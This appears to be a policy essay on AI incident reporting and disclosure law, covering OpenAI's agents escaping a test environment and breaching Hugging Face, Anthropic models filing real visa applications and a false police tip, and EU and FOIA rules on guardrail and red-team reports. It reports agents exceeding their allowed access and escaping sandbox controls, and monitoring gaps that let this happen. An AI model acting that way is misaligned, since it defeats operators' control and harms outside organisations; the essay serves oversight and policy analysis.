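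Hugging Face also published advice that could help other defenders immediately. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, they were blocked by the models' guardrails, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and advised other companies to have one ready. A sealed report to a state office would not have reached the security teams that needed this advice.

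In July, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know, including several questions from the researcher Stephen Casper. OpenAI answered many of these questions at least partly in August. The table lists OpenAI's main answers and the risk of publishing them.

| Question | What OpenAI had said by August 26 | Would the answer help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| **How hard was it to escape the test environment?** | The agents combined several previously unknown flaws | The details would, until someone fixes the flaws |
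| **What drove the models to do it?** | They rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible | Very little |
| **How did the safeguards differ from those on public models?** | Several protections, including monitoring of the models' reasoning, did not run on these tests | Yes, while the gap remains open |
| **How and when did OpenAI detect the breach?** | A security alert on July 19 | The date would not, but the exact rule behind the alert could |
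| **Were there earlier signs?** | A team saw forbidden internet access in late May | No |
| **When did OpenAI warn Hugging Face?** | After making the connection on July 20 | No |
| **What safeguards will apply when testing resumes?** | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | A general description would not, but exact settings could |

Much of the information that explains the incident would not help attackers if published. For example, OpenAI reported that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. This helps other developers see how impossible tasks can lead a model to break rules.

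The answers that would not help attackers include the ones most embarrassing to OpenAI. Its staff had noticed signs of the problem about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, but the managers who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand the significance of those signs. OpenAI also found that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both facts itself, but it did so five weeks after its first post. It may have needed some of that time to establish them.

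The outside investigation was narrower. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood examined only the period from June 26 to July 13, and agreed at OpenAI's request not to look into how well the relevant safeguards had worked, how far the security failures extended, or how well the company had investigated and repaired them. Some of that work could have produced details useful to attackers. But investigators can examine a safeguard in private and publish only their conclusions, so that risk is a better reason to limit what they publish than what they investigate.

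The attorney general's lawsuit suggests that OpenAI left much more unpublished. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the complaint's figures: the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but it had told the public about only 27 of these cases. Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta also said the company had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

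OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out over something every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state's figures are allegations, and they don't show why OpenAI omitted any given incident. Some of the omitted incidents may have been trivial, and others may have involved weaknesses that hadn't been fixed. If the figures are right, though, about two thirds of the incidents were missing from the public record. The state seems to have learned the larger number by investigating, and Bonta's office had served a subpoena on September 30. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

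### Public scrutiny and confidential reports

The best evidence for publishing incident reports comes from the days after OpenAI's announcement. Arnold and Llerena describe how employees of OpenAI and its competitors, academics and online sceptics scrutinised the published facts and identified the most important missing ones. Most people with the relevant expertise work outside government, so a report that only officials could read would not have reached them.

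Publication can also help the people affected. Hugging Face's notice advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. It also gave AI developers a description of the attack to compare with their own records, four days before OpenAI says it made the connection.

One argument for confidentiality is that an early report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, or distract the people trying to contain the incident. Arnold and Llerena would let a company send a simple notice first and a fuller report once it has dealt with the problem, or sooner if officials ask. A delay would be enough to address the concerns about unfixed flaws and unfinished investigations. Arnold and Llerena also want clear rules to protect companies' confidential information.

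Candour is harder to protect, because a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information that makes an incident report useful. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a useful report describes what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time.

OpenAI's experience will not reassure other companies about disclosing incidents. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told it to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama opened an investigation later that month, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California sued in November. The states had good reasons to investigate, but any developer that has kept a similar incident quiet has so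 far avoided this attention. As long as reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose more will tend to attract more scrutiny.

A company that fears a lawsuit needs a promise about how officials will use what it reports. Sealing the report from the public gives little assurance that officials won't use it against the company, because California can pass a sealed report to other state agencies. The state could make that promise and still publish much of the report.

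### GovAI's proposals

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara from the AI governance think tank GovAI, addresses several of these problems. It observes that the public had learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities about the breach, but the brief says EU rules don't require an independent investigation either.

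Its first recommendation is to make developers report near misses, meaning events that could have become incidents but did not, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report what its staff saw in late May, well before any agent reached Hugging Face. But a near-miss report may describe a weakness that attackers could still exploit and have not yet exploited, so the case for keeping it confidential at first is stronger than it is for a report on a publicly known incident. Officials would also need a way to handle large numbers of minor reports.

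GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI invited them, and they had to accept its conditions. If the law required an investigation, it could set the scope so that a company could not exclude its own decisions. The brief also recommends specifying what data developers must preserve, since an investigator cannot reconstruct events from deleted logs.

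The brief proposes piloting safe harbour arrangements, which would encourage early and candid reports by giving companies some legal protection for what they report. Aviation has long collected reports of close calls on similar terms. But a negligent company could escape liability by reporting its own negligence. Legislators could reduce this risk by protecting only the report, leaving prosecutors and victims free to prove their case with other evidence. They could also withdraw the protection from a company that reports late or leaves out important facts.

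The final recommendation is for developers to plan how to fix their failures, for someone to check that they have done so, and for the lessons to reach the rest of the industry so that other developers can protect their own models. California's law does not provide for this sharing.

### Anthropic's visa applications and the federal response

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and used that. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems, according to Hoefer. Anthropic itself told the government about the episode and made it public, so both officials and outside researchers could learn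 from it. California's law would almost certainly not have required a report, because nobody came to harm and the episode showed little about catastrophic risk.

The White House responded through its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, which said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The plan therefore gives the information to the federal government and leaves publication as a separate decision.

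It is unclear how firmly the law binds companies to report incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, had found a month earlier that no federal law generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents, and state laws require notice when certain personal data leaks, but a model that misbehaves in a test may trigger neither duty.

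The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach both appear to fit this definition. If an outsider manipulated the agent into misbehaving, the guidance does not treat the case as primarily a control incident.

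The guidance also covers near misses and creates channels for sharing information with the three agencies about both incidents and near misses. It asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs, find the root cause and write an after-action report. Such a report could answer most of the questions that outsiders were asking in July, but sharing it is voluntary, and the channels lead to the agencies rather than to the public. The federal definition is much broader than California's, but only California's duty carries penalties.

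In another incident that Anthropic disclosed, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and that the police criticized the delay of roughly two months. California's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report an incident months later and still comply. The police also needed the warning more urgently than any regulator did, because they might have acted on the tip. The three state laws do not generally require a developer to warn the organization that its model has affected.

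## The European Union: full reports to the regulator, summaries to the public

Companies that follow the European Union's code of practice give the regulator nearly everything, including detailed descriptions of their guardrails, and publish a summary. By contrast, no official in California, New York or Illinois has an express right to read a company's unredacted framework. EU officials can therefore catch a false or incomplete summary more easily, but the public has to rely on them to check.

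### The AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

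The details are in the Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. The Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2, 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

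The Act's confidentiality rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, binds the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the Act. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, except in a few situations listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. They must also avoid compromising inspections and investigations. The Code confirms that Article 78 applies to whatever companies send to the AI Office under the Code.

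### What the AI Office learns about guardrails

A company must give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. It may redact only what national security laws require it to redact. For example, an American developer that had tested a model with classified nuclear information might have to leave out the results. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

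Much of the model report specifies the model's guardrails. The company lists the topics on which the model should refuse requests and provides the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. It describes every safety measure and its limitations, and explains why the measures are robust enough against jailbreaks and other attacks. It also compares the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. This comparison matters because a weak filter is a much bigger problem on a model that would be dangerous without it.

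The report must include all test results that bear on systemic risk and explain how the company ran and scored each test. The company must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and more if the AI Office asks. Random selection makes it harder for the company to show officials only flattering examples. The company must also justify its view that the remaining risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail.

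Some of the most detailed information stays with the company until officials request it. The company must keep detailed descriptions of its tests and safety measures for at least ten years after release, twice as long as California requires for unredacted documents. The Code does not mention classifier thresholds, but they would fit most naturally in these records. Keeping them there would leave less to steal for someone who broke into the AI Office, but it also means that officials must know what to ask for.

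### What the public summary can leave out

Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can skip the summary for a model that meets the Code's criteria for being about as safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

When a company does publish, it may remove material to keep its safety and security measures effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. The Code does not define sensitive commercial information and has no public-interest override for this part. The summary of a model report must still describe the results and the guardrails at a high level.

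Unlike California's law, the Code does not require companies to describe or justify what they remove. Readers expect a summary to leave things out, so they cannot tell whether a company omitted a test result because it was dangerous, embarrassing or unimportant.

Suppose a company explains in its summary that a classifier screens conversations for requests about biological weapons and that outside testers found the classifier robust. The table lists what the company might have left out.

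| Omitted detail | Does the omission protect the guardrail? | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Score at which the classifier blocks a request** | Yes | Little, if they know how often it makes mistakes |
| **Prompts that got past it** | Yes, at least until the company blocks them | Little, if they know how many there were and how serious |
| **Signals that trigger a review of an account** | Yes | Some ability to judge privacy and fairness |
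| **Products that run without the classifier** | Partly, since attackers could go there instead | Knowledge of how much the guardrail covers |
| **Share of attacks that succeeded** | Very little | The main evidence that the classifier works |
| **Share of harmless requests it blocks** | No | The cost to legitimate users |
| **Testers' time and level of access** | No | Any idea of what "robust" means |

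Omitting the testing conditions is especially bad. "Robust" could mean that skilled testers with full access failed after 1,000 hours, or that they gave up after an afternoon. Neither fact would help anyone get past the classifier. A high success rate for attacks might encourage people to try, but that is a reason to improve the classifier before release rather than call it robust.

Companies have a commercial motive to hide these figures, because customers might prefer a rival with better ones. Companies could use the Code's vague wording to justify hiding them. The list of products without the classifier is a harder case. A company could reasonably publish the proportion of its users that the guardrail covers and give the list only to the AI Office.

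The AI Office holds both versions, so it can see when a summary leaves out a bad result. But the Code does not require officials to approve removals, and it gives outsiders no procedure for challenging a removal.

A company also does not have to restore a passage once the danger has passed. Companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and publish updated summaries where a summary is necessary. Each update would be a natural time to describe weaknesses the company has since fixed.

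### Serious incidents

The Code requires much fuller incident reports than California's four-field form. A company must report the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. It must also analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any guardrail that failed. It may redact only what other EU law requires it to.

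A company must send its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then update officials at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A cyberattack by a model can count as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, which avoids the main gap in the American definition.

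Keeping these reports confidential makes sense until the company has fixed the weakness. But the Code never requires anyone to publish an incident report, or even an anonymized yearly summary like those the American states will produce. It anticipates that the AI Office may pass relevant information to other developers, who must then take it into account when they identify risks, but it does not require the Office to do so.

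### Can a journalist obtain the full report?

The EU's general access law, *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001*, gives citizens and residents a right to documents that EU institutions hold, including those they receive from companies. A journalist could therefore use it to ask the Commission for a model report without giving a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to answer, with a possible extension. If it refuses, the journalist can ask it to reconsider and then go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

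The exceptions fall into two groups that suit AI safety information fairly well. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, and no public interest can override that refusal. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. On paper, the Commission could keep a working jailbreak for a weapons filter secret but might have to release an embarrassing test result.

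If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest. An exception lasts only as long as the content justifies it, normally for at most 30 years, although commercial information can stay secret for longer. California's sealed incident reports are subject to neither a partial-release rule nor a time limit.

In practice, the Commission often avoids examining the document at all. Under its procedural rules (European Commission, 2024), it presumes that releasing certain kinds of file would cause harm. These include files from procedures under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, "and comparable administrative procedures". The rules do not name the AI Act, but the Commission could easily argue that AI Act procedures are comparable. An applicant would then have to show an overriding public interest in releasing a document they had never seen.

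Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* objects that no court had recognised such a presumption for the Digital Services Act when the Commission adopted the rule. The public-interest override may not help applicants much. Wyatt's *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure* critically examines how the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the override and, judging by the title, concludes that it is weak.

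### The refusal to release X's risk report

There seems to be no ruling yet on a request for an AI model report. In an earlier dispute over 14 documents about the drafting of the AI Act, the Commission withheld two and parts of others. It later settled the complaint, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024). The closest precedent for a model report involves the social media platform X.

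In September 2023 a journalist asked the Commission for X's first risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. The Commission refused, first to protect X's commercial interests and later also to protect an investigation it had since opened. It relied on a general presumption and did not assess the report passage by passage. X eventually published a redacted version, but the journalist still wanted the redacted passages.

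The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) found maladministration. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, held that the Commission must assess for itself what is sensitive and cannot rely only on the company's view. The Commission had argued that scrutinising a platform's compliance was a private interest. Anjinho disagreed, and cited the rapid development of AI tools as one reason the public needs timely information about risks. The Commission did not follow her recommendation. More than two and a half years after the request, the journalist still had only X's redacted version.

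The precedent only partly helps anyone who asks for a model report. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their risk assessments with limited redactions, so X could not expect its whole assessment to stay secret. AI companies have to publish only a summary, and the Code promises them confidentiality for the rest, so the Commission could more plausibly treat a full model report as confidential. It would still have to explain why harmless passages, such as the number of hours testers spent on a guardrail, needed protection.

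### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first major test of its new powers began in October 2026, when it requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face breach and similar break-ins by Anthropic's models. It also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisation based in the EU. As of December 6, it was still assessing the companies' replies and had not opened formal proceedings (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter expected proceedings to begin in December or January.

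Article 2(8) of the Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents broke out during tests, so the incidents may therefore fall outside the Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. Stanciuc describes the opposing argument that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports that reading, because its signatories agree to assess risks and report incidents over a model's entire life, including development. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, and a court may well have to decide.

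If the Commission opens proceedings, it can test companies' claims to secrecy more closely than any American state can. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials require a company to substantiate each claim and briefly describe every redacted item. If the company doesn't, they may treat the information as not confidential. They can also disclose a genuine secret when an overriding interest justifies it, but they must first give the company at least a week to object.

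This procedure resembles the one Hattingh proposed for the American states, but it exists mainly to let an accused company see the evidence against it. It covers documents obtained for the proceedings and gives journalists no right to start a review. A journalist who requested the companies' replies now would probably be told that disclosure could harm the Commission's inquiries.

### Trusting a regulator that the public cannot check

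The journalist in the X case raised the main objection to the EU's approach: if the Commission always refuses access to full reports, nobody outside can challenge companies' redactions. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman strengthened this objection. It said it had not contested what X withheld, which shows that a regulator can have the full text for years without questioning the published version.

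The AI Office may also struggle to read everything closely. It has more than 140 staff, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. In May 2026, it welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026).

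Defenders of the system can reply that a regulator with the full text can act on it. The X case also supports their argument, since the Commission opened its formal investigation within about three months of receiving X's risk assessment, partly on the basis of what the assessment contained. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code, and anything else the company's employees can use. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have recent contracts with AI companies, and can keep a model off the market in an emergency.

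The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that would be $15 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

These powers make it risky for a company to deceive the regulator, but they help much less if the regulator is overworked, reluctant to confront a company or under political pressure to leave it alone. Other people can see some of the same documents. Rules from the European Commission (2025) allow the AI Office to share what it obtains from companies with a scientific panel of independent experts, who must also keep it secret. The Ombudsman inspected X's full report before criticising the Commission, so an independent official can sometimes check whether secrecy is justified and tell the public. But she can't order the Commission to release anything, and her inquiry took more than a year and a half.

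The AI Office could make itself easier to trust without releasing guardrail specifications or anything else that would help an attacker. Each year it could publish how many summaries it had compared with the full reports, how many removals it had questioned, and how often the company had then restored the text.

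## The US Freedom of Information Act: no general exemption for security

Unlike the EU's access law, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has no general exception for public security. A federal agency that wants to withhold an unclassified document because it could help attackers must show that it falls under one of nine exemptions, most of which Congress wrote for other purposes. For AI companies' safety records, the easiest exemption to use is the one for business secrets, which applies about equally well to a harmless test score and a working jailbreak.

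FOIA doesn't cover a company's own files, but federal agencies now hold some of the same information. OpenAI, for example, tests its safeguards against biological misuse jointly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body within NIST.

### How a request works

A requester describes the records they want and doesn't have to give a reason. The agency normally has 20 working days to answer. If the requester asks for expedited processing, the agency must decide within 10 days whether to grant it. Agencies often miss these deadlines. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who litigates for journalists, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

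If the records contain a company's confidential information, the agency normally has to warn the company, which can object and sue to prevent the release. The agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt passages. A requester can appeal within the agency and then go to federal court.

The judge decides the matter afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and makes the agency justify what it has withheld, according to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. The agency usually has to produce a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the exemption that applies. The judge can also read the records in private.

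Under a "foreseeable harm" rule added in 2016, an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many FOIA cases, held that agencies must explain this harm concretely. Once an agency has done so, most exemptions let it withhold the record however much the public needs it.

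An agency that loses in court may have to pay the requester's legal costs, but FOIA doesn't fine agencies for withholding too much.

| Exemption | What it covers | Difficulty with AI safety records |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Properly classified national security information | Most company test reports are unclassified |
| **3** | Information that another statute keeps secret | Congress must have passed a statute that fits |
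| **4** | Trade secrets and confidential business information | Danger to the public is irrelevant |
| **5** | Internal advice, drafts and legally privileged material | Rarely covers a company's own documents |
| **7(E)** | Law enforcement techniques and guidelines | An agency must have compiled the record for law enforcement |
| **7(F)** | Law enforcement records that could endanger someone's life or safety | The same |

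Exemption 3 covers information that other statutes protect from disclosure. Some of these statutes protect critical infrastructure information and sensitive transport security information. Another, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects certain warnings about cyber threats that companies share with the government.

### Milner and the explosives maps

Until 2011, agencies had something close to a general security exemption. Exemption 2 covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency", which suggests rules on matters such as parking and sick leave. But in 1976 the Supreme Court left open whether it might also cover material that would help people evade an agency's regulations. In *Crooker* (1981), a case about a training manual for federal firearms agents, the D.C. Circuit held that agencies could withhold "predominantly internal"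 material if releasing it would significantly risk helping people get around the law.

Lawyers called this reading "High 2", and used "Low 2" for ordinary personnel records. Agencies could apply High 2 to almost any internal document whose release posed a security risk. Courthouse News reported that agencies' use of Exemption 2 grew by 344% from 1998 to 2006, while their use of all exemptions grew by 83%.

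Glen Scott Milner lived near Naval Magazine Indian Island, a base in Puget Sound where the Navy stores munitions. He asked for the data and maps the Navy used to decide how far apart to keep its explosives. These show how far the damage from an explosion would reach. The Navy refused, saying that disclosure would threaten the base and the surrounding community. A federal appeals court agreed, because a terrorist could use the maps to work out where an attack would do the most damage. Milner's neighbours could have used the same maps to find out whether they lived within range of an explosion.

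In *Milner v. Department of Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled for Milner by eight votes to one. Justice Kagan's opinion for the Court relied mainly on the ordinary meaning of "personnel". A personnel department deals with hiring, pay and discipline, and maps of hypothetical explosions concern none of these. The government argued that the maps told Navy staff how to do their jobs. Kagan replied that many agency documents help employees do their work, so accepting this argument would let agencies withhold far too much. She concluded that Exemption 2 covers only Low 2 material.

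Justice Breyer, the lone dissenter, would have kept a reading that courts and agencies had found workable for 30 years. Kagan acknowledged that the decision would force agencies to make considerable adjustments, and she didn't argue that the maps were safe to publish. But she pointed out that the government could classify sensitive documents under Exemption 1, rely on another statute under Exemption 3, or use Exemption 7 for law enforcement records. If none of these was enough, it could ask Congress for a new exemption.

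Justice Alito agreed with the result and wrote separately about Exemption 7. He argued that law enforcement includes preventing crime and keeping places secure, as well as investigating past crimes. He said a record created for another purpose could also qualify for the exemption. For instance, an architect's plans for a federal building might become exempt once officials had given them to the people guarding it.

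Under *Milner*, a federal agency can't withhold a jailbreak merely by showing that it would help attackers. The agency needs an exemption whose wording covers the jailbreak, and the Court left it to Congress to write a better exemption.

### Congress writes a balancing test for the Pentagon

In March 2011, the National Security Archive (2011), a group that campaigns for access to government records, reported speculation that the Department of Defense would go to Congress. On December 31, 2011, Congress enacted section 130e of the U.S. Code, *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of critical infrastructure security information* (2013), which applies only to that department.

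Section 130e lets the Secretary of Defense exempt information from disclosure if it would reveal weaknesses in the department's critical infrastructure. This includes explosives safety information, such as maps like the ones Milner wanted. The Secretary must first determine in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reason for preventing it. The determination and a statement of its basis are available to the public on request.

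This is closer to a good rule for AI safety information than any of FOIA's general exemptions. Officials must identify a real weakness, consider what the public would lose, and put their reasons in writing. But the official who weighs the public's interest runs the department that wants secrecy, so the test still depends on outside review. Milner later sued the department for records about building an explosives-handling wharf, and the department cited section 130e among other exemptions. In *Milner v. Department of Defense*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes its letter to the court supporting Milner's position on the balancing test.

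Section 130e applies only to the Department of Defense, so CAISI, which is part of the Department of Commerce, can't use it to protect a company's test results. Civilian agencies have mostly had to rely on Exemption 7 instead, as Justice Alito suggested.

### The flood maps in the PEER case

Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a non-profit, believed that poor management had made two dams on the Rio Grande hazardous. It requested records from the US Section of the International Boundary and Water Commission, the federal agency that runs the American side of the dams. The agency released many of them but withheld an expert report on possible structural defects in Amistad Dam, parts of the emergency plans for both dams, and maps of the areas that would flood if either dam broke.

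The agency at first relied mainly on Exemption 2. After *Milner* it switched to Exemption 5 for the expert report, 7(E) for the emergency plans and 7(F) for the flood maps. The D.C. Circuit upheld the agency's use of Exemption 7 in *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. United States Section*. Judge Kavanaugh (2014) adopted Alito's view that preventing attacks is part of law enforcement. He also held that an agency doesn't need to be a police force to use Exemption 7, as long as the record was compiled for law enforcement purposes. The flood maps qualified because they would help officers keep order in an emergency and help prevent attacks on the dams.

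Kavanaugh then had to decide whether releasing the maps could reasonably be expected to endanger anyone. He thought common sense suggested that it could, and that the evidence confirmed this. The evidence included a Department of Homeland Security alert about an alleged plot by drug traffickers to blow up Falcon Dam. For the emergency plans, he called the risk that an agency must show under 7(E) "a relatively low bar". The Department of Energy (2014) soon cited the case to support using 7(F) for any information that creates a risk of harm, not only the names of people in danger.

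PEER objected that the ruling would stop communities from learning about plans for disasters that could affect them. The agency had withheld more than 75 flood maps while acknowledging outside reviews that found both dams in "urgent" need of repair. Families downstream would be the main victims whether a dam was attacked or failed from neglect. They could use the maps to plan an escape or press for repairs. Exemption 7(F) did not require Kavanaugh to weigh those benefits against the danger, whereas section 130e would have required the Secretary of Defense to do so.

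The expert report was probably the record most embarrassing to the agency, which withheld it under Exemption 5 as internal advice rather than as a security risk. The court sent the question of whether the agency could do so back to the lower court, to find out whether Mexican officials had helped write the report. If they had, the exemption might not have applied.

### Argus Leader widens the exemption for business secrets

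The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 easier to use in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores received through food stamps, the government's food aid programme. Since a 1974 decision by the D.C. Circuit, courts had generally treated a company's information as "confidential" only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information. The trial judge found that release could cause some competitive harm, but not substantial harm. The department accepted the ruling, but a grocery trade association intervened and appealed, as FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) recounts.

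The association won by six votes to three. Justice Gorsuch held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. He did not decide whether such information is confidential without that assurance.

Defenders of the decision say the old test had no basis in the wording of the law. When Congress passed FOIA in 1966, "confidential" meant private or secret, whether or not disclosure would cause substantial harm. Kagan, who had relied on ordinary meaning to narrow Exemption 2, joined the majority that used it to widen Exemption 4. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had urged the Court to reject the narrow reading. Defenders also have the practical argument that a company will tell the government more about its weaknesses in voluntary AI testing if it can predict that the information will stay private.

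In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), Breyer, joined by Ginsburg and Sotomayor, dissented in part (Willamette Law Online). He thought the old test demanded too much harm but would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business. He feared that companies and officials would otherwise keep information from the public merely because secrecy was convenient. This is a serious objection in AI, where a company can easily treat all its unpublished test results as private.

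The 2016 foreseeable harm rule may restore part of what the critics lost. It did not apply to the newspaper's request, which predated it. In 2022 another federal appeals court held that an agency using Exemption 4 must show foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. The government can reply that it does not need to show harm because the Trade Secrets Act already prohibits officials from releasing such information.

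*Argus Leader* also changed the rules less for information from voluntary AI testing than for information that companies have to submit. Since 1992 the D.C. Circuit had protected voluntary submissions that the company would not normally release to the public, without requiring proof of substantial harm.

### How the exemptions would apply to a red-team report

Suppose a company gives CAISI a report on a classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons. CAISI promises to keep it confidential, and a journalist later requests a copy. This example and its figures are invented.

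| Passage | Most likely exemption | Would release help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers got past the classifier in 31 of 400 attempts** | 4 | Very little |
| **The 31 prompts, nine of which still work** | 4, perhaps 3 or 7(F) | Yes, especially the nine |
| **Score at which the classifier blocks a request** | 4 | Yes |
| **An answer explaining how to grow a pathogen** | 1 if classified, otherwise perhaps 4 | Yes, and no fix to the classifier would change that |
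| **Testers had two afternoons and no access to account monitoring** | 4 | Very little |
| **A manager shortened the tests to meet a launch date** | 4, but doubtful | No |
| **CAISI staff's advice on whether to test again** | 5 | Usually not |

The success rate would probably be exempt, although it would be of little use to attackers. The company has kept it private, CAISI has promised confidentiality, and customers might choose a different product if they knew the figure. The journalist could argue that a safety statistic is not commercial information. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that information does not become commercial merely because its release could have commercial consequences. The journalist could also demand a concrete explanation of the harm to the company's business. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is sure to succeed.

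The prompts are more dangerous, but the exemptions based on danger fit them poorly. Under Exemption 3, CAISI could cite the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects descriptions of ways to defeat a security control. But the Act is about attacks on computer systems and the data in them, so it would fit a prompt that makes an AI agent hand over passwords better than one that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen.

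Exemption 7(F) would fit the danger the prompts pose, but CAISI tests models and does not enforce the law. Under *PEER*, the exemption could still apply if someone had compiled them for a law enforcement purpose. If CAISI had sent them to the FBI to help agents recognise people seeking weapons, the government would have a good argument for 7(F). Otherwise, it would probably have to rely on Exemption 4. Whether the government can withhold the prompts because they are dangerous could therefore depend on who else in the government has received them.

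The blocking score is a simpler case. It is useful to attackers, but it is also a technical detail that a rival could copy, so Exemption 4 fits it well.

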